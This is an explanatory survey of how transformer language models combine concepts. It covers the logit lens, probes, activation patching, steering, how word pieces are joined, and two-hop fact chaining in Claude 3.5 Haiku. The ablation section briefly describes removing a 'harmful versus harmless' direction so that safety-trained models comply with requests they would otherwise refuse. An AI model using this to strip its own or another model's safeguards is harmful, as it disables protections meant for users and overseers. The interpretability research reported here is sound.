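# Where transformer language models combine concepts, and whether those concepts can be isolated and steered

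## How layers pass information, and what it means to combine concepts

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes text and computes a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. It does this in a stack of layers. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 96. The rules a layer follows come from weights set in training, not from a programmer, so researchers have to work out afterwards what the layer computes. The field that attempts this is called mechanistic interpretability.

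Suppose a prompt lists several landmarks, each followed by a capital city, and ends with "Taq-i Kisra". The right continuation is "Baghdad". Someone who knows the monument would get there by recalling that it is in Iraq, whose capital is Baghdad. "Iraq" is an intermediate concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), who give this example in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, asked whether models compute such intermediate concepts. If a model does compute "Iraq", it does so somewhere between the first layer and the last, and the computation should leave a trace there. If it doesn't, it must map the monument directly to the city. Khandelwal and Pavlick found signs of both, depending on the task.

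### Inside a layer

Before a model processes text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which may be whole words or fragments. GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and its tokenizer splits "autoregressive" into "aut" and "oregressive". Each token has its own vector, called an embedding, which in the largest GPT-2 is a list of 1,600 numbers.

The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector that the model keeps at each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) centres its account of transformers on this vector. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its result back to it. The stream does no processing of its own, so at any depth it is the sum of the token's embedding and everything that earlier layers have added. A layer can therefore use the stream to pass information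 to a much later layer.

Write $h_i^{l}$ for the residual stream at position $i$ after layer $l$. A layer changes it in two steps, which Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out in this form (the symbols here differ slightly):

$$m_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + \mathrm{Attn}^{l}\big(h_1^{l-1},\dots,h_i^{l-1}\big)$$

$$h_i^{l} = m_i^{l} + \mathrm{MLP}^{l}\big(m_i^{l}\big)$$

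The first line is attention, the only step that moves information between positions. Several heads work in parallel. Each head assigns a weight to position $i$ and every earlier position, applies a linear transformation to the stream at each of them, and adds the weighted sum of the results to the stream at position $i$. One pair of matrices sets the weights, and a separate pair independently determines what the head copies. In the Taq-i Kisra prompt, the name spans several tokens, and only the earlier examples show that the answer should be a capital. Attention has to bring information from both the name and the examples to the position where the answer will appear.

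The second line is the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which transforms the vector at one position without looking at any other. Leaving out biases, it is a sum over neurons $u$:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(m) = \sum_u g\big(m \cdot w_u^{\mathrm{in}}\big)\, w_u^{\mathrm{out}}$$

The dot product measures how far the stream points along the neuron's input vector $w_u^{\mathrm{in}}$. A nonlinear function $g$ turns this number into an activation, which scales a fixed output vector $w_u^{\mathrm{out}}$ that the neuron adds to the stream. The nonlinearity is important for combining concepts because without it the whole MLP would be one linear map, and its response to "Iraq" and "capital" together would be the sum of its responses to each. With $g$, a neuron can stay at zero for either concept alone and become active only when both are present.

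After the last layer $L$, a fixed matrix $W_U$, the unembedding, converts the stream at the final position into a score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The step from stream to scores is linear, apart from a normalisation that rescales the vector. Researchers can therefore split the score of "Baghdad" into one contribution from each attention head and each MLP. This split counts only direct contributions. A middle layer that added "Iraq" to the stream might contribute almost nothing directly to the score of "Baghdad" and affect it only through what later layers compute from "Iraq".

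### Features, and why they might overlap

A feature is a property of the text or the situation that the model represents internally, such as the language of a passage or whether the subject of the sentence is plural. The term is hard to define precisely, and *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three working definitions without firmly committing to any. Researchers usually assume that a model stores each feature as a direction in the space of activations, and that the length of the vector along this direction gives the feature's strength. If two features have strengths $x_1$ and $x_2$ and directions $d_1$ and $d_2$, the stream contains $x_1 d_1 + x_2 d_2$. Only the way features are stored and added is linear. Detecting that a sentence is sarcastic may take many nonlinear layers, even if the result is stored as a single direction.

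This is the linear representation hypothesis, which has a strong version (all features are directions) and a weak one (some are). The classic example is that in word vectors, king minus man plus woman lands near queen. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, point out that such arithmetic was less reliable than the famous example suggests. GloVe word vectors solved 75% of analogies on one test and fewer than 30% on a larger one.

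The strong version looks wrong. GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, for instance, arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong claim almost certainly false for transformers, but grants that directions approximate many features well enough to be useful. The weak version is hard to test because hardly any result could refute it. Lee and colleagues want every claim of linearity tied to a particular model, layer, dataset and definition of the feature, and one of their cases shows why the definition matters. Earlier researchers trained a small GPT on records of Othello games and then looked for the state of the board in its activations. Linear classifiers that tried to tell black stones from white ones were right 62 to 75% of the time. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues tried "my stone" against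 "your stone" instead, and accuracy rose to 99%, which showed that the model did represent the board as a set of directions.

Lee and colleagues also point out that the best-known mathematical arguments for linearity cover only the last layer, because they derive linearity from how the unembedding works. For earlier layers, including the middle ones, the support is empirical.

A vector of 1,600 numbers has room for only 1,600 perpendicular directions, and a language model presumably needs far more features than that. The residual stream also has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons writing to it. A single MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway up a 50-layer model, the neurons below outnumber the dimensions by a hundred to one. According to the superposition hypothesis, models fit in more features than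 dimensions by giving them almost perpendicular directions. This causes interference, because one active feature then looks like several others being slightly active. If most features are absent most of the time, interference is rare and the benefit of representing more features outweighs the errors it causes.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues showed that superposition is possible by training tiny networks to compress 20 artificial features into 5 dimensions and then reconstruct them. When all the features were usually present, the network kept the five most important and dropped the rest. As the researchers made the features rarer, the network began to store extra ones in overlapping directions, at first as exactly opposite pairs. A purely linear network never did this, because storing the extra features depended on a nonlinearity that could filter out small amounts of interference. The researchers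 said they did not know how much of this carried over to real models. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, even when a linear readout must be able to recover each one.

If superposition holds in language models, single neurons will usually respond to several unrelated things, and isolating one concept means finding its direction among many overlapping ones. Sparse autoencoders, which are networks designed to separate these directions, are based on the hypotheses of superposition and linearity.

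### Joining, chaining and applying

A model combines, or composes, concepts when it uses two or more earlier representations to compute a new one that none of them contains alone. Researchers use these terms for several processes, and evidence that a model performs one is weak evidence that it performs the others.

Joining makes one concept out of several tokens. Neither "aut" nor "oregressive" means much by itself, and "Taq-i Kisra" names a monument only as a whole. Ferrando and colleagues describe attention heads that attend only to earlier pieces of the same word, which is roughly what joining would require.

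Chaining feeds the result of one step into the next. Khandelwal and Pavlick write the task as $g(f(x))$, where $x$ is the landmark, $f$ finds its country and $g$ finds the country's capital. But a model may solve the task without computing $f(x)$, because it could have learned to link the landmark directly to the capital.

Applying an operation to an argument takes one step, $f(x)$, but here the operation varies as well as the argument. The model should follow "bogus" with "authentic" after a list of antonym pairs, but with a Spanish word after a list of English words and their Spanish translations. It has to extract the operation from the examples, hold it in some form, and apply it to a word that may never have appeared with it. Khandelwal and Pavlick cite earlier work on one-step tasks in which the argument was visible in the lower layers and the answer replaced it in higher layers, with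 the switch occurring in particular MLPs.

The Taq-i Kisra prompt plausibly calls for all of these at once.

### The logit lens and two pictures of the middle layers

In 2020 the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *interpreting GPT*, tried something simple on GPT-2. The unembedding turns the final state of the residual stream into probabilities over tokens, and nothing prevents anyone from applying it to an earlier state:

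$$\mathrm{lens}(h^{l}) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h^{l})\big)$$

This method, called the logit lens, shows what the model would predict if the remaining layers were skipped. The output might have been gibberish, because a model could rotate its vectors at every layer without losing information. To explain why it made sense, nostalgebraist suggested that each layer only adds to a shared stream, and that a standard penalty on large weights during training favours many small changes over a few big ones.

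In the 48-layer GPT-2, readouts from the earliest layers were nonsense or crude guesses. A fairly good guess emerged around the middle, and later layers refined it. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", one of the earlier guesses was "oreceptor", which later layers replaced with the correct "oregressive". The readouts almost never resembled the input token, so nostalgebraist speculated that GPT mostly "thinks in predictive space", immediately turning its input into a guess at the output and then revising that guess. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose and colleagues (2023) took the same view, that each layer incrementally updates a hidden prediction of the next token. Because the plain lens fails on some models, they trained a small correction for each layer.

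Some evidence in the original post doesn't fit well with the idea that the model erases its input. In one test the model had to repeat the word "plasma" from earlier in the passage. It did so correctly, but "plasma" rose to the top of the readout only in the very last layers, so the middle layers carried whatever the model had retained of the word in a form that the lens barely registered. Readers then suggested comparing each layer with the input as well as the output. In that comparison the input token often ranked in the hundreds or low thousands out of 50,000, which is far from erased. The author cautioned that the lens shows only some of what is going on.

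A deeper problem is that the lens can only output tokens. Whatever a middle layer holds, the lens turns it into a ranked list of vocabulary items, which looks like a list of guesses. Suppose the lens returned "Iraq" at a middle layer for the Taq-i Kisra prompt. On nostalgebraist's view, "Iraq" is a bad early draft that later layers correct to "Baghdad". On a rival view, it is a concept that the model has worked out and will use, but has not yet tied to any output.

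*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) presents the rival view. It studies Anthropic's Claude models using the Jacobian lens, a logit lens corrected for the average effect of the remaining layers. It describes a middle band of layers holding concepts that neither repeat the input nor predict the next token, and a last few layers that mainly represent the next token.

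Both pictures allow "Iraq" to appear in the readout, so the readout alone can't show which is right. Replacing "Iraq" with "Egypt" in the middle of the computation would distinguish them. If "Iraq" was only a draft, later layers still have the name of the monument and should correct the error, so the answer should remain "Baghdad". If later layers were using the country to find the capital, the answer should change to "Cairo".

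### Reading, patching and ablation

Reading a model's internal vectors is the easiest way to gather evidence. Besides the lenses, the main tool for this is the probe, a simple classifier, usually linear, trained on those vectors. To look for sentiment, a researcher collects residual stream vectors for positive and negative sentences, trains a probe to tell them apart, and tests it on new sentences. If a linear probe succeeds, the vector perpendicular to its dividing boundary is a candidate for the sentiment direction.

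A successful probe shows that information is present, but the model may not use it. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the final-layer residual stream recovered the right answer in 74% of the trials where the model had answered wrongly, 37 times the rate of chance. Only the unembedding lies between that stream and the output. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) suggests that such gaps arise because a probe and the model's own readout can pick up different directions in the same vector. In training checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B, probes could distinguish singular from plural subjects before the unembedding expressed the difference. For the same reason, failing to find a concept with the logit lens is weak evidence that the concept is missing.

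A probe can read information that the model doesn't use. The information may merely correlate with something the model does use, or it may be left over from an earlier step, because whatever a layer adds to the residual stream stays there until another layer cancels it. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) studied networks of a different design that solve Sudoku and mazes. Probes decoded many properties of the puzzles, but the directions they found had no special causal role in the solution. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) sensibly conclude that researchers should use probes to form hypotheses and then test them with interventions.

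Activation patching is one such intervention. A researcher runs the model on "Paris is in" and saves the output of one MLP, then runs the model on "Rome is in", replacing the same MLP's output with the saved vector. If the prediction flips from "Italy" to "France", the vector carried information that decides between the two. The size of the change in the output measures the vector's effect, including any effect through later layers, which the logit lens leaves out. But a patch can only detect what differs between the two prompts. Both answers here are countries, so the experiment can't show where the model represents that a country should come next.

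A finer version exchanges a single direction and leaves the rest of the vector alone. If $u$ is a direction of length one, $h$ the current vector and $\tilde h$ the vector from the other run, the patched vector is

$$h' = h - (h\cdot u)\,u + (\tilde h\cdot u)\,u$$

An operation like this could change "Iraq" to "Egypt" without changing the information that the prompt asks for a capital, if the country and the request for a capital lie along separate directions.

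In ablation, researchers remove a component or direction and measure what the model loses. The simplest method sets a component's output to zero. A less disruptive one replaces the output with its average over many prompts. Dropping the last term of the formula above removes a single direction. Ferrando and colleagues describe how Arditi and colleagues took the average difference between a model's internal states on harmful and on harmless instructions, then removed that direction everywhere in the model. Models with safety training then complied with requests they would otherwise have refused.

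Ablation can make a component seem more or less important than it is. Setting a component to zero may push the network into a state it never enters in normal use, in which case the damage isn't evidence that the network normally relies on that component. Other components sometimes compensate for the missing one, so a model that performs just as well without a component may still have been relying on it.

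### Steering

Steering adds a chosen vector to the residual stream while the model is running:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

Here $v$ is the direction of a concept and $\alpha$ sets how strongly to push along it, with a negative value pushing the opposite way. The direction can come from a probe or from the difference between the average activations on two contrasting sets of prompts. For example, adding a negative multiple of a sentiment direction is enough to make a model write text of the opposite sentiment.

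Steering provides slightly different evidence about how a model works than patching does. Patching inserts a value that the model produced on another prompt, whereas in steering the researcher chooses $\alpha$, which may be larger than any value that occurs in ordinary use. Successful steering shows that later layers respond to the direction, but it is weaker evidence that the model relies on that direction without intervention. The response often grows steadily with $\alpha$ over a useful range, according to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, but this is not guaranteed for a given concept or at large values of $\alpha$.

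## Joining word pieces into one concept in the early layers

The tokenizer of Llama-2-7B, a 32-layer model from Meta, cuts "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". None of these pieces means north or east, so the model has to recognise the whole sequence to get the word's meaning. Researchers call this step detokenization.

Attention runs only backwards, so at "n", the first piece of "northeastern", the model has no access to the last piece, "astern". The model can first combine all four pieces at "astern", and most experiments look for the whole word there.

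### What the last piece comes to hold

In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) first tested whether Llama-2-7B distinguishes words from strings that resemble them. They took 10,000 English words that the tokenizer splits and made nonwords by shuffling the pieces, keeping pieces that typically begin or end words in those positions. They then used a simple classifier to distinguish words from nonwords based on the vector at the last piece. Its accuracy was little better than chance in the first layers, rose quickly between layers 2 and 6, and peaked at 89% in layer 13. With the second-to-last piece of longer words, it reached only 61%, so the signal depends on the word being complete.

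To test whether the vector also identifies the word, the researchers took words that have their own token, such as "cats", and fed them to the model in two or more pieces ("ca", "ts"). At each layer, they checked which of the model's input embeddings was closest to the vector at the last piece. This is a logit lens with the input embeddings in place of the unembedding. Around layer 15, the closest embedding was that of the original word more than 80% of the time. When the researchers added typos instead of splitting words cleanly, the figure was about 40%.

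Words without their own token have no embedding to compare with, so Kaplan and colleagues took the vector at the last piece of each word and inserted it into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat a word. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out the full word in up to 64% of cases, although it had never received such a vector as input during training. They concluded that the model has an "inner lexicon" larger than the tokenizer's vocabulary. For 22.6% of the words, no layer's vector got the model to write out the word. The lexicon may lack these words, or the model may represent them in a form that this prompt doesn't reveal.

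A word's pieces become harder to read as the whole word becomes readable. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, trained linear probes on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B to identify the token at a given position and the tokens just before it. The probes' accuracy on both fell steeply in the early layers at the last token of a name such as "Star Wars", but not at "Star" or at other tokens in the prompts. Accuracy fell in the same way at the last pieces of ordinary words in Wikipedia articles.

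Feucht and colleagues call this erasure, which is a little too strong. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiment, the same model regenerated all the pieces of a word from the single vector at the last piece, so that vector still determined the spelling. The two results are compatible if the early layers replace a record of the pieces with a representation of the word, from which later layers can recover the pieces.

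Erasure is also an unreliable sign that the model treats a sequence as a unit. Feucht and colleagues scored sequences by how much the probes' confidence in the tokens inside them fell between layers 1 and 9, with a penalty if confidence in tokens outside them fell too. In 500 Wikipedia articles, 45% of the sequences this method selected for Llama-2-7B were names or words of several tokens, but it found fewer than 2% of all the multi-token names and words in the text. For Llama-3-8B, only 5% of the selected sequences were names or words of this kind, though some of the others were plausible units, such as "gold medalists".

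### How attention brings the pieces together

Kaplan and colleagues found that in the first two or three layers, the second piece of a two-piece word attends strongly to the first piece, much more than a whole word attends to the token before it. Attention to the first piece then drops by up to 90%. These measurements show in which layers this attention occurs, but not how a head selects the right token.

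In GPT-2, part of the answer is visible in the weights. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, studied the first attention layer of the smallest version without running the model on any text. The input to that layer at position $i$ is a token embedding $e_i$ plus a learned vector $p_i$ for the position, divided by a normalising factor $\sigma_i$. The score that decides how much position $i$ attends to an earlier position $j$ is

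$$s_{ij} = \frac{(e_i+p_i)\,W\,(e_j+p_j)^{\top}}{\sigma_i\,\sigma_j} + \frac{b\,(e_j+p_j)^{\top}}{\sigma_j}$$

where the matrix $W$ and the vector $b$ come from the head's weights and biases. Multiplied out, this gives six terms, which the researchers could examine separately.

The term $e_i W e_j^{\top}$ measures how strongly one token attends to another, regardless of their positions. Kamoda and colleagues fixed the current token as "iens" and computed this term for every token in the vocabulary. In head 7, "sap" scored highest and "Al" second, which give "sapiens" and "Aliens". For "Jackson", the top names were Peter, Jesse and Michael. To test this more broadly, they measured how well each head's scores identified the tokens that most often come before a given token in web text. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, head 7 scored 0.88. Head 1 scored only 0.40 because it mostly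 attends to copies of the current token.

Two other terms, $p_i W p_j^{\top}$ and $b\,p_j^{\top}$, depend on position. One oscillates and the other increases almost steadily, and together they favour the nearest tokens. So head 7 attends more to tokens that are both close by and likely to form a word with the current one. Complete words should not merge with their neighbours, but Kamoda and colleagues could not find where the model turns this preference off.

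Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, used activation patching on Llama-2-7B to measure how much of the joining a head does, which a preference in its weights doesn't show. Like Kaplan and colleagues, they split words that have their own token, so the intact word could serve as a reference. Their measure of success, canonicity, is the cosine similarity between the vector at the last piece and the vector for the intact word, near the end of the network. Canonicity is 0.91 for "poor", split into "po" and "or", but only 0.48 for "error", split into "err" and "or".

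Canonicity also predicts whether the model will continue a split word as it would the intact word. In the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, the model's top next-token prediction matched its prediction after the intact word 78% of the time, compared with 24% in the lowest fifth. When joining fails, the model often treats the last piece as the start of a new word. After "advance" plus "d", it predicts "raft" and "iet", which would complete "draft" or "diet".

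"Poor" and "error" end in the same piece here, so any difference between the two runs at "or" must come from the first piece. Busigin and Pinter took the attention output at "or" from the "poor" run and inserted it into the "error" run. If attention carries the needed information from the first piece, the vector at "or" should move closer to its value in the "poor" run. Over about 6,400 such pairs, patching the attention output of Layer 1 (the second layer, since they count from zero) closed 53% of the gap, more than any other single component. The same patch on ordinary pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat" closed about 6%, so the effect is much larger when the two tokens belong to one word.

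Three heads accounted for most of the effect. Their output had an average cosine similarity of only 0.05 with the embedding of the whole word, so attention seems to deliver information about "po" rather than the concept "poor".

### What the MLPs add

Early evidence that MLPs combine the pieces comes from *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023). Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues searched Pythia, a family of open research models, for neurons that respond to a compound such as "social security" but not to "social" or "security" in other combinations. For each of the 21 compounds they tested, they found many neurons that did this almost perfectly. In a larger body of text, however, the same neurons also responded to many unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest Pythia model responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven".

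The model can still tell "social security" apart by using several neurons at once. Gurnee and colleagues summed the activations of three neurons from one layer, and the sum separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else. Each neuron has other triggers, but the three rarely share them, as superposition predicts. The early layers also had neurons with large input weights and strongly negative biases, which fits superposition because a negative bias keeps a neuron near zero unless several inputs push it up together. But nobody changed these neurons to see whether later layers used them.

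To test the role of MLPs, Kaplan and colleagues split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing", then removed the MLP outputs at "ing" that matched the whole word. This affected about 5% of layers, but the share of words they could read from the residual stream fell from 85% to 18%. Removing the same number of MLP outputs at random had almost no effect. The test is partly circular, because removing vectors that point towards a word is bound to make that word harder to read.

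A second test avoids this problem by looking at the model's answers. The researchers asked the model for the capitals of countries whose names they had split in two, and it got 88% right. Removing random MLP outputs lowered accuracy to 74%, and removing the outputs that matched the country's name lowered it to 41%. The model therefore used information about the country from the MLPs to find its capital.

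Busigin and Pinter isolated the MLP's effect by comparing words that share their first piece, such as "fo" plus "lder" and "fo" plus "od". The attention output is nearly the same in both runs, and patching it closed only 1% of the gap. Patching the Layer 1 MLP output closed 53%. They conclude that attention transmits the first piece and the MLP combines it with the second.

The 53% probably overstates how much combining this one MLP does. Its output may carry information about "lder" alone as well as about "folder", and the patch moves both. Pairs that share their last piece give a cleaner test, because the MLP's output can then differ only through information from the first piece. In those pairs, no single MLP closed more than 28% of the gap, and the effect was spread over several layers. When Busigin and Pinter set the Layer 1 MLP output to zero, average canonicity fell from 0.95 to 0.78.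 Removing Layer 0's MLP output had a similar effect. Removing any one MLP after Layer 3 made little difference, so the combining happens early, across several MLPs.

Researchers disagree about whether the MLPs look up a stored word or compute it from its parts. Kaplan and colleagues describe retrieval from a "soft" lexicon, in which several vectors make up a word. Busigin and Pinter multiplied the Layer 1 MLP output by factors from 0 to 4 and found that canonicity rose smoothly up to a factor of 1, the normal strength, and then declined. They argue that a lookup would have produced a sudden jump. But they scaled the output after any lookup would have happened, and adding more of a stored vector would also give a smooth curve. Scaling the MLP's input would be a better test.

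### Longer words and other models

Words split into more pieces take more layers to combine, but not many more. Busigin and Pinter replaced the whole vector at the last piece, one layer at a time, and recorded the layer at which this closed 80% of the gap. It was Layer 2 for two-piece words, Layer 5 for three-piece words, and Layer 6 for six-piece words. The pieces in between help pass information along. Corrupting them at Layer 2 lowered canonicity by 9% in three-piece words and by 21% in five-piece words.

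These depths are shallower than those in Kaplan and colleagues' work because patching detects when the last position has enough information for later layers to finish the word. A lens detects the word only once the vector resembles an entry in the embedding table, which can take several more layers.

Busigin and Pinter found the same division of labour in twelve models from eight families, but the number of layers it took up varied. Six of the models use rotary position encoding, which makes attention depend directly on the distance between tokens, and all six reached the 80% mark for two-piece words by Layer 3. Five others learn a separate vector for each position, as GPT-2 does, and reached it between Layers 5 and 10. Locating the previous token may take several layers when attention doesn't depend directly on distance, though Busigin and Pinter haven't tested this explanation.

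The result limits what one can infer from Kamoda and colleagues' analysis of the weights. The first layer of the smallest GPT-2 already favours the right neighbours. But in the two larger versions that Busigin and Pinter tested, patching the last position after Layer 1 closed only 2.3% of the gap, so that position held almost nothing that could change the word. Unless the small model works differently, most of the joining in GPT-2 happens in later layers.

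All of this patching evidence comes from single-token words that the researchers split artificially. A name like "Taq-i Kisra" has no single-token version to compare with. For such names, there is good evidence that the last token comes to represent the whole name, but no comparable evidence on which components produce that representation.

### Pooling tokens into words and phrases

If a model has joined the pieces of a word by some layer, it might no longer need a separate vector for each piece. *Where Do LLMs Compose Meaning?* (Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas, 2026) tests this with a method called Constituent-Aware Pooling. At a chosen layer, the method replaces the vectors of all tokens in a word with a single vector, then runs the remaining layers on the shorter sequence. It does the same with whole phrases identified by a parser. The single vector is the mean, the sum or the coordinate-by-coordinate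 maximum of the originals, or the vector of the last token.

The experiment used eight models with 124 million to 8 billion parameters, from the GPT-2, Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. The models had to name a term from its definition, give a synonym, or give a more general term (a hypernym), such as "animal" for "cat". The results include only prompts that the model had answered correctly without pooling. The table gives some of the drops in accuracy, in percentage points, for models without extra training on the tasks.

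| Model and task | What was pooled, and how | 1% depth | 25% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, definitions | words, mean | 25.0 | 5.9 | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| Llama-3-8B, definitions | words, last token | 100.0 | 94.6 | 60.4 | 8.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, synonyms | words, mean | 99.9 | 83.5 | 50.6 | 10.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, hypernyms | words, mean | 100.0 | 77.0 | 24.4 | 4.5 |
| GPT-2 large, definitions | words, last token | 23.1 | 19.4 | 6.3 | 0.8 |
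| Qwen-3B, definitions | words, mean | 12.3 | 8.6 | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| Qwen-3B, definitions | phrases, mean | 94.4 | 89.9 | 74.7 | 62.2 |

Aljaafari and colleagues conclude that there is no particular depth at which models compose meaning. They suggest that training on next-token prediction rewards a model for keeping tokens separate and integrating them gradually over many layers.

Pooling does less damage at later layers, but this is weak evidence of where composition happens. Pooling at a later layer leaves fewer layers to disrupt, and at the very end only the final position affects the answer. The small drops on definitions are also weak evidence that pooling does little harm, because most words in a definition are single tokens, and pooling by word shortened these prompts by only 3% on average in GPT-2 and Qwen.

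A drop in accuracy could mean that the model has not formed the word, or only that the pooled vector is in a format that later layers can't use. Aljaafari and colleagues ran controls on the definition task, using models they had first fine-tuned on it. Rescaling the pooled vectors to their original length usually changed little, so their size was not the main problem. Grouping tokens at random did more damage than grouping them by word. In GPT-2 large at 25% depth, accuracy was 37% with random groups and 92% with words. The researchers take this as proof that the damage reflects linguistic structure and not merely unfamiliar activations. If the random groups merged about as many tokens, the result also suggests that the pieces of a word already belong together in a way that random tokens don't, as detokenization predicts.

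The remaining control copied the pooled vector into every position of the word, so that the sequence kept its length. Accuracy in the same model and layer fell from 92% with the single pooled vector to 10% with the copies, although both contained the same information about the word. A drop this large must therefore come from the format, so accuracy after pooling can't directly measure whether the model has composed the word.

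Kaplan and colleagues have more direct evidence that format matters. They added new tokens to Llama-2-7B for words it normally receives in pieces. To build each token's embedding, they took the vector at the word's last piece, from the first layer where they could read out the whole word, and mapped it into the embedding space. They then briefly trained this mapping, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. On Wikipedia text, the model predicted 51.9% of tokens correctly with these embeddings, 52.2% with its original vocabulary, and 47.3% when the new embeddings started from the average of the pieces' embeddings. On Arabic text, the corresponding figures were 53.2%, 53.5% and 21.1%. So the model can work with one vector per word if it has computed that vector itself. This holds only for words that Kaplan and colleagues could read out.

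The damage from keeping only the last token is harder to explain, because that token should hold the joined word. In Llama-3-8B the damage was still almost total at 25% depth, far beyond the layers where joining seems to happen. One possible cause, unrelated to words, is the loss of the special marker that Llama and Gemma normally place at the start of the text. Many attention heads direct spare attention to this first token. If the pooling merged the marker with the first word, keeping only the last token would delete it. That would explain why pooling shortened definitions by about 10% in Llama and Gemma but 3% in GPT-2 and Qwen, and why the collapse occurred only in Llama and Gemma. This is a guess, and it doesn't explain the drops of almost 20 points in GPT-2 large and Qwen-3B. Later layers probably still use some information from the earlier pieces.

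Aljaafari and colleagues' conclusion is more convincing for phrases. On definitions, averaging the vectors of each phrase made Qwen-3B lose most of its correct answers at every depth. Keeping only the last token of each phrase lowered its score by 88 points at 25% depth, 40 at 75% and 2 at the end. Pooling by phrase hurt Llama's and Gemma's performance so badly that the researchers left those results out. Format may also explain some of these losses, but nobody has shown that a model gathers an ordinary phrase into one vector that can replace all its words.

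## Chaining two facts or two tasks inside one forward pass

Once a model has gathered a name like "Dallas" or "Taq-i Kisra" into one vector, later layers can use that vector to look something up. Finding the capital of the state containing Dallas takes two lookups, or hops, and the second depends on the result of the first. Researchers call the intermediate result, Texas, the bridge entity. A model that writes out its reasoning (a chain of thought) can write "Texas" and continue from there. If a model has to answer immediately, it must do both hops in one forward pass, a single run through the layers that produces the next token.

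### Tracing the path from Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) looks for the two hops in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Haiku continues with "Austin". It might first work out that the state is Texas, or it might have learned a direct link from Dallas to Austin in training.

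To tell these apart, researchers need to see how one feature activates another, and MLPs make this difficult. A sparse autoencoder can split a vector into features, but each feature is typically a combination of many neurons, and every neuron applies its own nonlinearity. In 2024, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explored transcoders as a way around this problem. A transcoder is a wide network trained to produce the same output as an MLP from the same input, with only a few of its units active at a time. Researchers can then trace connections between these units, which are often interpretable, and ignore the original neurons.

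Lindsey and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe in *Circuit Tracing*. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. If $m^{l}$ is the stream that the MLP in layer $l$ reads, the feature activations $a^{l}$ and the imitated MLP output $\hat y^{l}$ are

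$$a^{l} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{l}\, m^{l}\big), \qquad \hat y^{l} = \sum_{l' \le l} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{l' \to l}\, a^{l'}$$

JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Training brings $\hat y^{l}$ close to the real MLP output and penalises active features, so that few are active at once. The transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features.

The imitation is rough. Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs in a smaller, 18-layer model with their largest transcoder for it, and the top prediction stayed the same on only half of the test prompts. They therefore make a correction for each prompt they study, adding the part of each MLP output that the transcoder missed as a fixed error term. They also hold the attention weights and the normalisation at the values from the original run. The corrected model reproduces the original's output exactly, and the input to each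 feature is now a plain sum. A feature $s$ with activation $a_s$ contributes

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

to the input of a later feature $t$, where $w_{s \to t}$ adds up all the linear paths from $s$ to $t$ through the stream and the attention heads.

An attribution graph is a diagram of these contributions. Even after the researchers remove the unimportant ones, a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links, so they group features with similar meanings by hand. In the simplified graph for the Dallas prompt, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and "capital" features activate features that promote naming a capital. Both paths lead to features that promote the word "Austin".

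### Replacing Texas with California

The graph describes the imitation, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues tested it in Haiku itself by setting groups of features to negative multiples of their normal values. When they suppressed "Dallas", the "Texas" and "Austin" features weakened but the features for saying a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened the features for saying a capital and left "Texas" largely unchanged.

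They then identified the features for California by using the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". When they suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

This is the same test as exchanging Iraq for Egypt in the Taq-i Kisra prompt. Later layers did not change the answer back to "Austin", so "Texas" was a step in the computation rather than just an early guess at the answer. When the researchers inserted a place that was not a US state, they had to activate its features more strongly to change the answer. They suggest that such features fit less naturally into a circuit that normally handles states. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports similar swaps in Claude Sonnet 4.5, such as "ant" for "spider".

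The graph also contains direct links from "Dallas" to "Austin" that bypass Texas, so Haiku seems to use both the chain and a shortcut. The swap shows that a strong enough intervention on the chain overrides the shortcut, but not how much each contributes without one.

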